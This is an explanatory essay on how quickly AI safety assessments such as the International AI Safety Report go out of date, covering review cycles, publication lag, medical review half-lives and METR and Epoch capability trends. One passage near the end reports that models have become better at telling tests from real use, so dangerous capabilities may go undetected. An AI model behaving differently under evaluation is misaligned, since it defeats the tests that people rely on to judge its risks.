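# How often to assess AI evidence: review cycles, interim updates, living reviews and rapid briefings

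## Why do scientific assessments lag behind the evidence?

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what a body of research shows, written for decision-makers. The experts weigh published studies rather than run their own experiments, and state how sure anyone can be of the conclusions. Governments commission assessments because no minister can read several thousand papers, and because a judgement shared by a hundred experts is harder to dismiss than one expert's opinion. An assessment takes months or years to complete, and researchers keep publishing new work during that time.

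The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Its member governments agree on the scope of each report, and more than a thousand volunteer scientists draft and review the text. A full cycle takes several years.

For artificial intelligence (AI), the nearest counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the latest edition, including an Expert Advisory Panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

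The United Nations has since created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, appointed its 40 members in February 2026 and asked it for an annual report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

### From scoping to publication

Work starts with scoping, the choice of questions. For the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025, about half of the time between the two editions. Scoping helps assessors avoid questions that the literature can't answer or that nobody in government asked. According to the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007),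 the UN's environment programme launched a Global Biodiversity Assessment to serve the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the assessment struggled because the convention never formally authorised it.

Scoping also makes assessments less current. When the InterAcademy Council (2010), in *Climate change assessments*, reviewed the IPCC's procedures on behalf of the world's science academies, participants complained that governments settle the outline so early that new science has trouble getting in. An assessment can cite last month's papers and still follow an outline set years earlier.

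The choice of authors matters because an assessment's credibility depends largely on theirs. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the leaders of each working group pick teams with a range of views, expertise and regions. The AI Safety Report saves a round of nominations. The rules for its first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final say over scope, writers and wording, with the Expert Advisory Panel in an advisory role. Choosing authors quickly risks producing a team from one circle who share the same blind spots, and it can raise suspicions of bias even where there is none. The IPCC's slower process did not dispel such suspicions either, as few of the people who wrote to the InterAcademy Council knew why the IPCC chose some authors and not others.

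The authors then search for evidence and decide what counts. The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work, but can do so much more in some subjects than in others. In its Third Assessment Report, journal articles made up 84 percent of the references in the volume on physical science and only 36 percent in the volume on cutting emissions. The UK government acknowledged from the start that some sources for the AI report would lack peer review because the field moves so fast. A thorough search makes authors less likely to cite only what they already know and agree with. Some respondents told the InterAcademy Council that authors do this, and the Council suggested that chapters list every paper their authors had considered, including those they rejected.

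In drafting, assessors turn the collected studies into a judgement and state how confident they are in it. Rushing this step weakens the judgement in ways that readers can hardly see. The volume on climate impacts in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report assigned "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them, some of them too vague to refute.

Expert review is meant to catch problems that the writers miss. The 2026 AI Safety Report went through two rounds of it. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they knew, so they could correct mistakes before the panel saw them built into the argument. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. This second round was the only check by people outside the writing team on whether the chapters fit together. But reviewers' attention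 is limited. The National Research Council found that in the first US national assessment of climate impacts, a five-page summary of the climate science drew 18 pages of expert comment, while the underlying 60-page chapter drew three.

Review by governments, or by a panel they nominate, has a different purpose, which is to make the result harder to disown. IPCC delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and must agree to each line. Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's survey criticized this step more than any other, but most thought the governments' commitment worth having. The AI bodies have no such step. The Expert Advisory Panel gives only technical feedback, and under the first edition's rules a member who still disagreed at the end could have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UN neither reviews nor approves its own panel's findings. Leaving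 out government approval is probably the design choice that saves both bodies the most time, but it means that no government has endorsed the wording.

Revision takes most of the time. The IPCC (2024) requires its authors to answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts, and its Sixth Assessment Report drew 206,478 comments across all rounds, more than twice as many as the Fourth. For one volume, the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution* dates the expert review of the first draft to 29 April to 23 June 2019, and the start of the next review to 2 March 2020. Reviewers had eight weeks and the authors then had more than eight months to answer them, take in new literature and write a summary, so a tighter deadline for reviewers would have shortened only the smaller part of the process.

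An assessment that keeps expert review but cuts the time for revision loses much of the benefit of the review. The Fourth Assessment Report stated that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, citing a report by the conservation group WWF. Six experts read the passage in the first draft and none objected. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the next sentence had the glaciers still covering 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. Another doubted the claim for the western Himalaya and named papers to consult. The writing team noted that it had "missed to clarify" the first point and could not get hold of the papers for the second, and the claim was published. The InterAcademy Council attributed such lapses to tight revision schedules and to review editors who did not insist on an explanation.

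The last stage is publication, which includes copy-editing, citation checks and layout. This may be the safest stage at which to save a week, but critics can use a small mistake to discredit a whole report. After the glacier error and a leak of climate scientists' emails around the same time, polls in Britain and the United States found that public confidence in climate science had fallen, although many scientists pointed out that the main findings still stood.

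### How old the evidence is when someone reads it

The evidence cutoff is the date after which the authors add no new evidence. The publication lag is the time from the cutoff to publication, and the evidence age is the time from the cutoff to the day someone reads the report.

The lag is much shorter than the time it takes to produce a report, because authors keep adding papers while they revise. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC allowed papers that a journal had accepted up to roughly one to three months before the final draft was complete. Expert review therefore happens mostly before the cutoff. Final government comments and the line-by-line session come after it, and every day they take adds a day to the lag. Far fewer reviewers see a paper added in the last weeks than one included from the first draft.

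If the lag is L days and a new edition appears every T days, the evidence is L days old on publication day and L + T days old just before the next edition replaces it. If readers open the report at an even rate over that interval, the evidence is on average L + T/2 days old when they read it.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives 5 December 2024 as the end of its writing period, the nearest thing that edition has to a cutoff. The UK government (2025) published it on 29 January 2025. The next edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The lag from cutoff to publication (L) is therefore 55 days, and the interval between editions (T) is 370 days. The average evidence age is 55 + 185 = 240 days, and the maximum, for an official reading the 2025 edition just before its replacement,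 is 425 days, or almost fourteen months.

A shorter cycle cuts T and a shorter review after the cutoff cuts L, and the two are worth different amounts. A day off L takes a full day off the evidence age of every reader. A day off T takes a day off the maximum but only half a day off the average. In the 2025 case T was so much the larger that it dominates anyway:

- With T halved to 185 days, the average falls from 240 days to 147.5 and the maximum from 425 to 240.
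- With L halved to 27.5 days, the average falls only to 212.5 and the maximum to 397.5.
- With L at zero, which would mean publishing on the day the writing stopped, the average would still be 185 days.

Assuming that readership is spread evenly over time makes the shorter cycle look somewhat better than it is. Many people read a report in the week it appears, and for them only L matters. Important evidence also arrives on some days more than others. In the 55 days before the 2025 edition came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that led Bengio to add a note asking readers to keep later gains in mind.

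A shorter cycle also takes up more of scientists' time. The National Research Council observed in 2007 that the IPCC began each assessment as soon as it had finished the last, and reported a perception among scientists that assessments were coming faster than the science advanced. In AI, the complaint is that the science advances faster than the assessments. The Council's advice, which suits both cases, was to set the interval by how quickly new findings arrive and how quickly policy questions change, and to consider a narrower, "fast-tracked" assessment where those rates differ. The InterAcademy Council narrowed its own inquiry in a similar way. It had four months, so it left out issues it could not address in that time, said so, and still had 12 experts peer-review its text.

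### The evidence dilemma and the faster formats

Delay matters more because governments cannot simply wait for the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 Report, in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, says more bluntly that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

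According to the National Research Council, an assessment loses its relevance to policy if it comes too slowly and its credibility if scientists consider it premature. The US national assessment of climate impacts lost much of its relevance because it ran late and came out during a change of administration.

Faster assessment can reduce only part of this lag. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, that effects on productivity take time to appear, and that researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. These delays all come before any cutoff, so neither L nor T includes them. Test scores for a new model are available within days of its release, but studies of its effects on jobs or crime take longer. A quick report will therefore tend to have strong evidence about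 AI's capabilities but little about its effects.

Even so, a yearly cycle is too slow for the evidence that can change quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) said they published *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* between editions because significant changes can come within months, sometimes weeks. Such updates are one of six faster formats now in use across AI, climate science and medicine. The two from medicine are variants of the systematic review, in which researchers find, select and appraise all the studies on a question using a method they fixed in advance.

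| Format | What it is | What it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | An early version of a full assessment, which the authors publish while they carry on working | The wait for a first edition |
| Key Update | A short, focused report between full editions of the International AI Safety Report | T, for the topics it covers |
| Thematic brief | A short assessment of one emerging issue by the UN's scientific panel on AI | T, for that issue |
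| Special report | An IPCC report on a single subject, between or alongside its full assessments | T, for that subject; the full review remains |
| Rapid review | A systematic review whose authors leave out or simplify some steps | L |
| Living review | A systematic review whose authors search continually and revise when important new evidence appears | T |

A partial update brings only the subjects it covers up to date. The Key Update of October 2025 covered AI capabilities and their implications for a few risks. On everything else, its readers still had the evidence of December 2024. The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope and left them out, so T for those four subjects continued past 370 days.

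## How quickly do claims about AI go out of date?

On average, readers of the 2025 AI Safety Report saw evidence that was eight months old. Evidence that old does much more harm if a report's claims hold for ten weeks than if they hold for decades. Medical researchers have measured how long their own conclusions last, and part of their method can be applied to AI.

### The half-life of a medical review

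Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005, each of which pooled trials of a drug, device or procedure. They used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods best known for estimating how long patients live, to estimate how long reviews last before important new evidence appears. If no such evidence had appeared for a review when the researchers stopped looking, they could still include it as having lasted at least that long.

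The reviews stayed current for a median of 5.5 years. New evidence made 23% of them out of date within two years and 15% within one, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

These figures depend on what counts as being out of date. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007), by the same team, describes two kinds of signal that a review needs updating. To find quantitative signals, the team added the new trials to the old ones and recalculated the result. They counted a signal if the result gained or lost statistical significance, or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. For example, a review was out of date if a treatment had seemed to cut deaths by 30% and the recalculated figure was 10%. They ignored borderline shifts in significance, such as a p-value moving from 0.041 to 0.059.

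For the qualitative kind, they compared the wording of the review with that of later major trials, guidelines and textbooks, on a five-step scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A move of one step counted as a major change. A move of two steps, or evidence of serious harm or of a clearly better treatment, could invalidate the review. The team made these judgements without specialists in each subject, so some may be wrong.

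The results can fairly be summarized as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the reviews to go out of date. If reviews faced the same risk every year, a median of 5.5 years would mean that 1 − 2^(−2/5.5), or 22%, went out of date within two years, which is almost exactly what Shojania and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 12% for one year, but they observed 15%. The difference is probably due to reviews that aged before publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of eight months between the last search for studies and publication. When Shojania and colleagues counted from the last search instead of from publication, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year.

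Reviews go out of date faster in some subjects than in others. Reviews of heart treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years before reviews go out of date in fields where researchers publish a lot.

Medical reviews go out of date because researchers learn more about a treatment that stays the same. Claims about AI go out of date for this reason too, but also because companies keep replacing the systems, so a claim about what "the best AI models" can do refers to different models every few weeks.

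### How fast the best models improve

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

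p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The humans start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The estimated doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, using a separate benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), estimated a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 5.8. A doubling time of seven months is therefore a slow estimate by now, and four months is close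 to the recent pace.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations, which used much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

METR needed longer tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR introduced its first set of tasks in March 2025 and replaced it after ten months with a larger set, which had twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. Ninety-nine days later, on 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on the new set were unreliable. These tests come from one organisation,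 and a benchmark with more hard problems might last longer, though METR had built the second set partly to avoid this problem.

The research group Epoch AI produces a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, its newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about six points more than that trend would have predicted from the leading score in June.

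Epoch's data also show that the top-ranked model changed 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, with each model leading for a median of 52 days. Some of the differences were tiny, such as when OpenAI's o3-pro beat its o3 by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. Even so, at this rate the top model would change four or five times in the eight months between a typical medical review's last search and its publication.

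Evaluations often appear after the model they describe has been surpassed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in Epoch's index on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. METR added it to its public list on 3 February 2026, 77 days after release. METR is quick for a research group, taking at least a week or two per evaluation, but it can't test everything. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October 2026 that the list showed no update since 8 May. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 all came out in those five months.

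### How far an old figure falls short

If a quantity doubles every d months, a figure that is A months old understates its current value by a factor of 2^(A/d).

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 14 months | 4.0 | 11.3 | 25.4 |

The evidence in the 2025 AI Safety Report was 14 months old when the report was replaced. A time horizon measured that long ago would be a quarter of the current one if time horizons double every seven months, and less than a tenth if they double every four months.

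The formula also allows a rough comparison with medicine. Shojania and colleagues counted a review as out of date if the size of an effect changed by 50%. A quantity that doubles every 131 days grows by 50% in 77 days. By that test, a statement about the longest tasks AI can do lasts about eleven weeks, whereas the median medical review lasted five and a half years. The comparison somewhat favours medicine, because it compares the fastest-moving kind of AI claim with conclusions about treatments that don't change.

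The formula's most obvious limit is its dependence on the doubling time. For a figure that is 14 months old, the error more than doubles if the doubling time is three months instead of four. The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's new task set alone shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, for largely the same models.

The starting figure may also be wrong. METR's January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of a later version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. Both revisions would have counted as signals in the medical study. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were growing more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. ErnestScribbler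 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%, so the estimate of how much horizons have grown since an old measurement is more reliable than the measurement itself.

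Doubling the time horizon also does not mean doubling ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, so nobody can say how large an improvement is. If he is right, the formula still works for the time horizon as a number, but a fourfold increase does not show that AI is four times more capable.

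The formula doesn't apply to the Epoch index because the scale has no natural zero. As Globaia explains, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else against them, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The right correction is to add points. At 14 points a year, a score 14 months old is about 16 points too low, which is four-fifths of the distance between those two models. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models or tests, and this alone can shift an old score by a few points.

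The formula gives the expected error, but progress comes in steps, so the actual error is zero until somebody releases a better model and may then jump. OpenAI's o1 led the Epoch index for 104 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before o3 overtook it.

### Which claims last longest

Even a careful forecast about AI can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and most likely between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. From there, the horizon would reach 38 hours by the end of December at METR's slowest doubling time, or 68 hours at its rate since 2023. Cotra did not take the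 12-hour figure literally, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Other kinds of claim keep longer. The lifetimes below are rough judgements, and only those for capability levels and growth trends rest on measurements.

| Kind of claim | What puts it out of date | Rough lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | A better model | Two to three months |
| "AI cannot do this" | A single success | Unpredictable, often months |
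| Growth trend | New models, or better tests | About a year |
| Mechanism | A change in how companies train models | Years |
| Social or economic effect | Wider or different use | Years |
| Law or company policy | A vote or an announcement | Until a particular day |

Statements that AI cannot do something are riskier than statements that it can. A claim that AI cannot solve a kind of problem becomes false the first time any model succeeds, and the claim that AI can solve it stays true from then on. A negative claim may also be false when written, because a model can fail through a poor set-up. For example, METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on its old testing software than on the new. A negative claim is safer when it names the models and the date. In the November evaluations, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.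 That will remain true of those models, but the next release could make it false of AI in general.

Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing stay accurate longer than estimates of their level, but they go out of date too. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Within a year, its figures for the period since 2023 showed a doubling time of just over four months. Epoch AI found that growth in its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An assessment that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated both the level of capabilities and how fast they were growing.

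Explanations of how AI works can outlast many generations of models. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. This helps explain why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at judgement, and it was as true of 2025's models as of 2026's. But a new training method could make such an explanation outdated all at once, whereas capability figures go out of date at a steady rate.

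The effects of AI on jobs, education or crime change more slowly, because they depend on how many people use it and for what. The evidence about them also arrives late, so a new study may describe tools from two years ago. Whether that matters depends on the finding. A finding that workers took a year to reorganise their work around a tool may well hold for its successor, but a count of the tool's errors probably won't.

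A description of a law or company policy stays fully accurate until the legislature or company changes the rule, and then it is wrong. Statutes usually specify when they take effect, while a company can rewrite its safety policy without notice. Checking either takes minutes, so there is little excuse for describing an outdated version in an assessment, even if the rest of the evidence is a year old.

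### Does all of it need a faster cycle?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how fast AI capabilities improve is a poor guide to how fast society will change. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adapt and firms are cautious where mistakes could have serious consequences. If they are right, evidence about AI's effects will stay current for years, and an assessment that is updated for each new model will take up experts' time with differences that hardly matter to a government.

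Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* tracked the reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Of 204 that were later updated and had a pooled result for their main outcome, only 8 changed their conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites a range of 3% to 9% for such changes and warns that frequent updates may waste resources. Shojania and colleagues found a much higher share of reviews, 23%, out of date within two years, partly because they also counted new caveats that didn't change the main conclusion.

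There is also evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

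A 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work doesn't by itself make the evidence last longer. If the gap stayed constant, real work would be about five doublings behind, or less than two years at the rate since 2023, and a figure for real work would go out of date just as quickly as one for the benchmark. Slower growth would make the evidence last longer, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is thin evidence for a trend, but more evidence of this kind would weaken the case for a fast review cycle.

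The medical figures apply less well to AI than they seem to. In 111 of the 204 updated Cochrane reviews, there were no new trials to add to the main result, which helps explain why few conclusions changed. Anyone updating an AI assessment after a year is likely to find new evidence about capabilities.

The slow spread of AI through the economy doesn't delay every harm. A criminal group can use a new model to write malicious software without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. AI companies can also adopt their own products quickly. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the doubling time for AI capabilities could get shorter, and evidence about them could go out of date sooner, even while most other workplaces change slowly.

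Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore convincing for claims about employment and productivity, where little may be lost by assessing the evidence once a year or less often. It is much weaker for claims about what a malicious user could do with the latest model. Those claims last only a few months, and governments would want them before the harm shows up in any statistics.

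## Were the major AI reports out of date when they appeared?

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Safety Report were both out of date about AI's capabilities on the day they appeared, but most of their broader conclusions lasted longer. In the 55 days between the 2025 edition's cutoff and its publication in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost much less to run. The report's chapters covered neither. The 2026 edition had a similar gap.

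### The Chair's note

Bengio put a two-page Chair's note before the key findings instead of revising the chapters. He wrote that o3 had significantly outperformed all earlier models on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On some of these tests, it did better than many, but not all, human experts. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, a result that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

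A chart compared o3's scores with those of models going back to June 2023. According to its caption, some newer models, including o3, had benefited from better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out a task) and more computing power during the test. Some of the jump in o3's scores may therefore have come from how OpenAI ran the model.

Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. The results suggested that developers could overcome earlier limits through inference scaling, or giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. This makes models more expensive to use, but R1 showed that researchers were already bringing the cost down. Bengio thought the trend could have "profound implications" for AI risks, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control.

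According to the note, there was no public information on how well o3 handled real work, especially open-ended tasks, and no evidence yet of its effects on the world. The available evidence could not confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

A note like the Chair's takes little time to write and reaches readers as soon as they open the report. The Chair's note was also right about the direction of progress. In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio attributed the year's gains mainly to training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answer. The note had given readers the gist of this about eight months earlier.

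However, the note did not correct the chapters themselves. Readers learned from it that the risk assessments predated o3, but not which sentences to discount or by how much. An official who turned straight to the section on cyberattacks would have read text written before o3, with no warning on the page.

The note also carried less authority than the chapters. The report's disclaimer describes it as a synthesis of existing research that does not represent the views of the Chair or any other individual, whereas the note gave one person's reading of a company announcement about a model that outsiders could not yet use. The 96 experts behind the report acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions about capabilities and risks. Two of them, Kapoor (a writer) and Narayanan (a senior adviser), doubt that rapid progress on tests means rapid change in society. They might have objected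 to the word "profound" in an ordinary review, but the note doesn't record whether anyone agreed or disagreed with it.

Bengio limited the danger by describing test scores and listing the unknowns. A late note is useful for warning readers that something important has happened, but it is a poor place for a new estimate of risk, which needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the report.

### The 2026 edition

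The next edition used evidence published before December 2025 and appeared on 3 February 2026, a lag of about 64 days, compared with 55 the year before. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by about a third in 55 days and by 40% in 64. If a report gave a time horizon that was accurate at the cutoff, the actual figure would have been higher by roughly that much on publication day.

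In the same 64 days, Gemini 3 Pro lost its lead in Epoch AI's index and METR replaced its set of tasks. The 2026 edition has no Chair's note in its table of contents. Its page of "key developments" covers the year since the previous edition, not the weeks after the cutoff.

A larger change came after publication. In April, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

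An update saying that only selected organisations could use a model like Mythos Preview would have been out of date after about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### Eight statements against later evidence

The table below checks eight statements from the two editions and the Key Update. They are not a random sample, so the number in each category is weak evidence about the reports as a whole. "Still true" means an official could repeat the statement in December 2026 without giving a date. "True only with its date" means the statement was fair at the time but would now mislead without the date. "Overturned" means the situation it described has ended.

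| Statement | Source | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents are a potential direction for further progress | Bengio, January 2025 | Some agents were completing multi-step tasks by October 2025 | Overturned |
| The best models answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam | Bengio, October 2025 | A stronger model took the lead the next month | True only with its date |
| AI succeeds half the time on some coding tasks that take people over two hours | Bengio, October 2025 | Time horizons of over five hours in January 2026 and about 12 in February | True only with its date |
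| Headline figures for jobs and wages have changed little | Bengio, October 2025 | No visible effect on the whole economy by November 2026, but signs of disruption for young workers | Still true |
| Agents reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | The trend they reported implies at least 90 minutes a year later | True only with its date |
| Leading systems fail at some simple tasks | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | The top model misread about half of the clocks in a test | Still true |
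| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Models can work alone for longer, and tests have become less reliable | True only with its date |
| By 2030, progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Nothing yet rules out any of the three | Still true |

Only one statement had gone out of date, because what it expected had happened. In January 2025, companies were investing in agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision), hoping they would complete longer projects. By October, people were using agents in limited ways for software development, web searches and planning trips, though they were still unreliable.

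The Key Update gave the 26% score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-written questions, "As of August 2025", so that statement will remain true. But it also reported that models from early 2024 scored below 5%, so readers should not treat 26% as current for long. Its figure of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, became outdated just as quickly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) describes a rise from 60% to nearly 100%.

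The Key Update in October and the next edition in February used different standards for coding tasks. The Key Update's figure of "over two hours" is for tasks on which AI succeeds half the time. The next edition's "about half an hour" is for tasks that AI completes reliably, a much stricter standard, so the lower figure does not mean that AI had become worse. Bengio and colleagues put the figure for reliable completion at under 10 minutes a year earlier, so it had at least tripled. Another tripling would bring it to 90 minutes by the end of 2026, and growth at METR's rate since 2023 would bring it to almost three and a half hours.

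A statement is stale if it was right when written but the world then changed, and false if it was wrong from the start. The two-hour figure was probably a little of both. METR later revised GPT-5's time horizon up by 55%, which alone would raise the figure from two hours to about three. A more frequent report would have included the later models sooner, but it could not have corrected this error before METR did.

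The statement about jobs and wages held up better, although it concerned totals, which can hide changes for particular groups. In April, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) said that workforce disruption had already begun and was affecting young workers first. But as Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), an expert panel found in November that AI's economic impact did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. These findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs make up a small part of the workforce. Similarly, the 2026 edition's finding of no effect on overall employment does not rule out effects on particular groups.

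The claim that AI fails at some simple tasks is less likely to go out of date than any single example of it. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of counting objects in an image, but one new model could make that example obsolete. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. That gap may close too, but the general claim would still hold as long as models failed at other tasks people find easy.

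Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The evidence above does not show that current systems can cause this. But the statement that AI systems can't cause it was about those of 2025, and later ones can work on their own for much longer. The 2026 edition also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test, and the statement can't be assumed to hold for newer models without testing them.

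The statement about 2030 still holds because it rules out almost nothing. Assessors can keep a report from going out of date by writing more statements like it, but these give a government little help in choosing between policies.

### Did the conclusions change?

Neither edition recommends specific policies, so the test is whether newer evidence would have led an official to a different decision. It probably would not have changed decisions about employment as a whole, but it might well have changed decisions about biological and cyber risks.

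In January 2025, Bengio had no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks from o3. By October, several developers had added safeguards to their newest models to prevent people from misusing the models' knowledge of biology and chemistry. According to the 2026 edition, the companies did this because their tests before release could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A year after the January report, an official who had read nothing newer might still have been asking whether such safeguards were necessary, when it made more sense to ask whether they worked.

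The evidence on cyberattacks changed faster. The 2026 edition, published in February, reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools to assist their operations. In April, Anthropic judged one of its own models too good at hacking for general release. The report's statement was still true, but an official deciding who should have access to such models, and which software to secure first, also needed to know about Anthropic's judgment.

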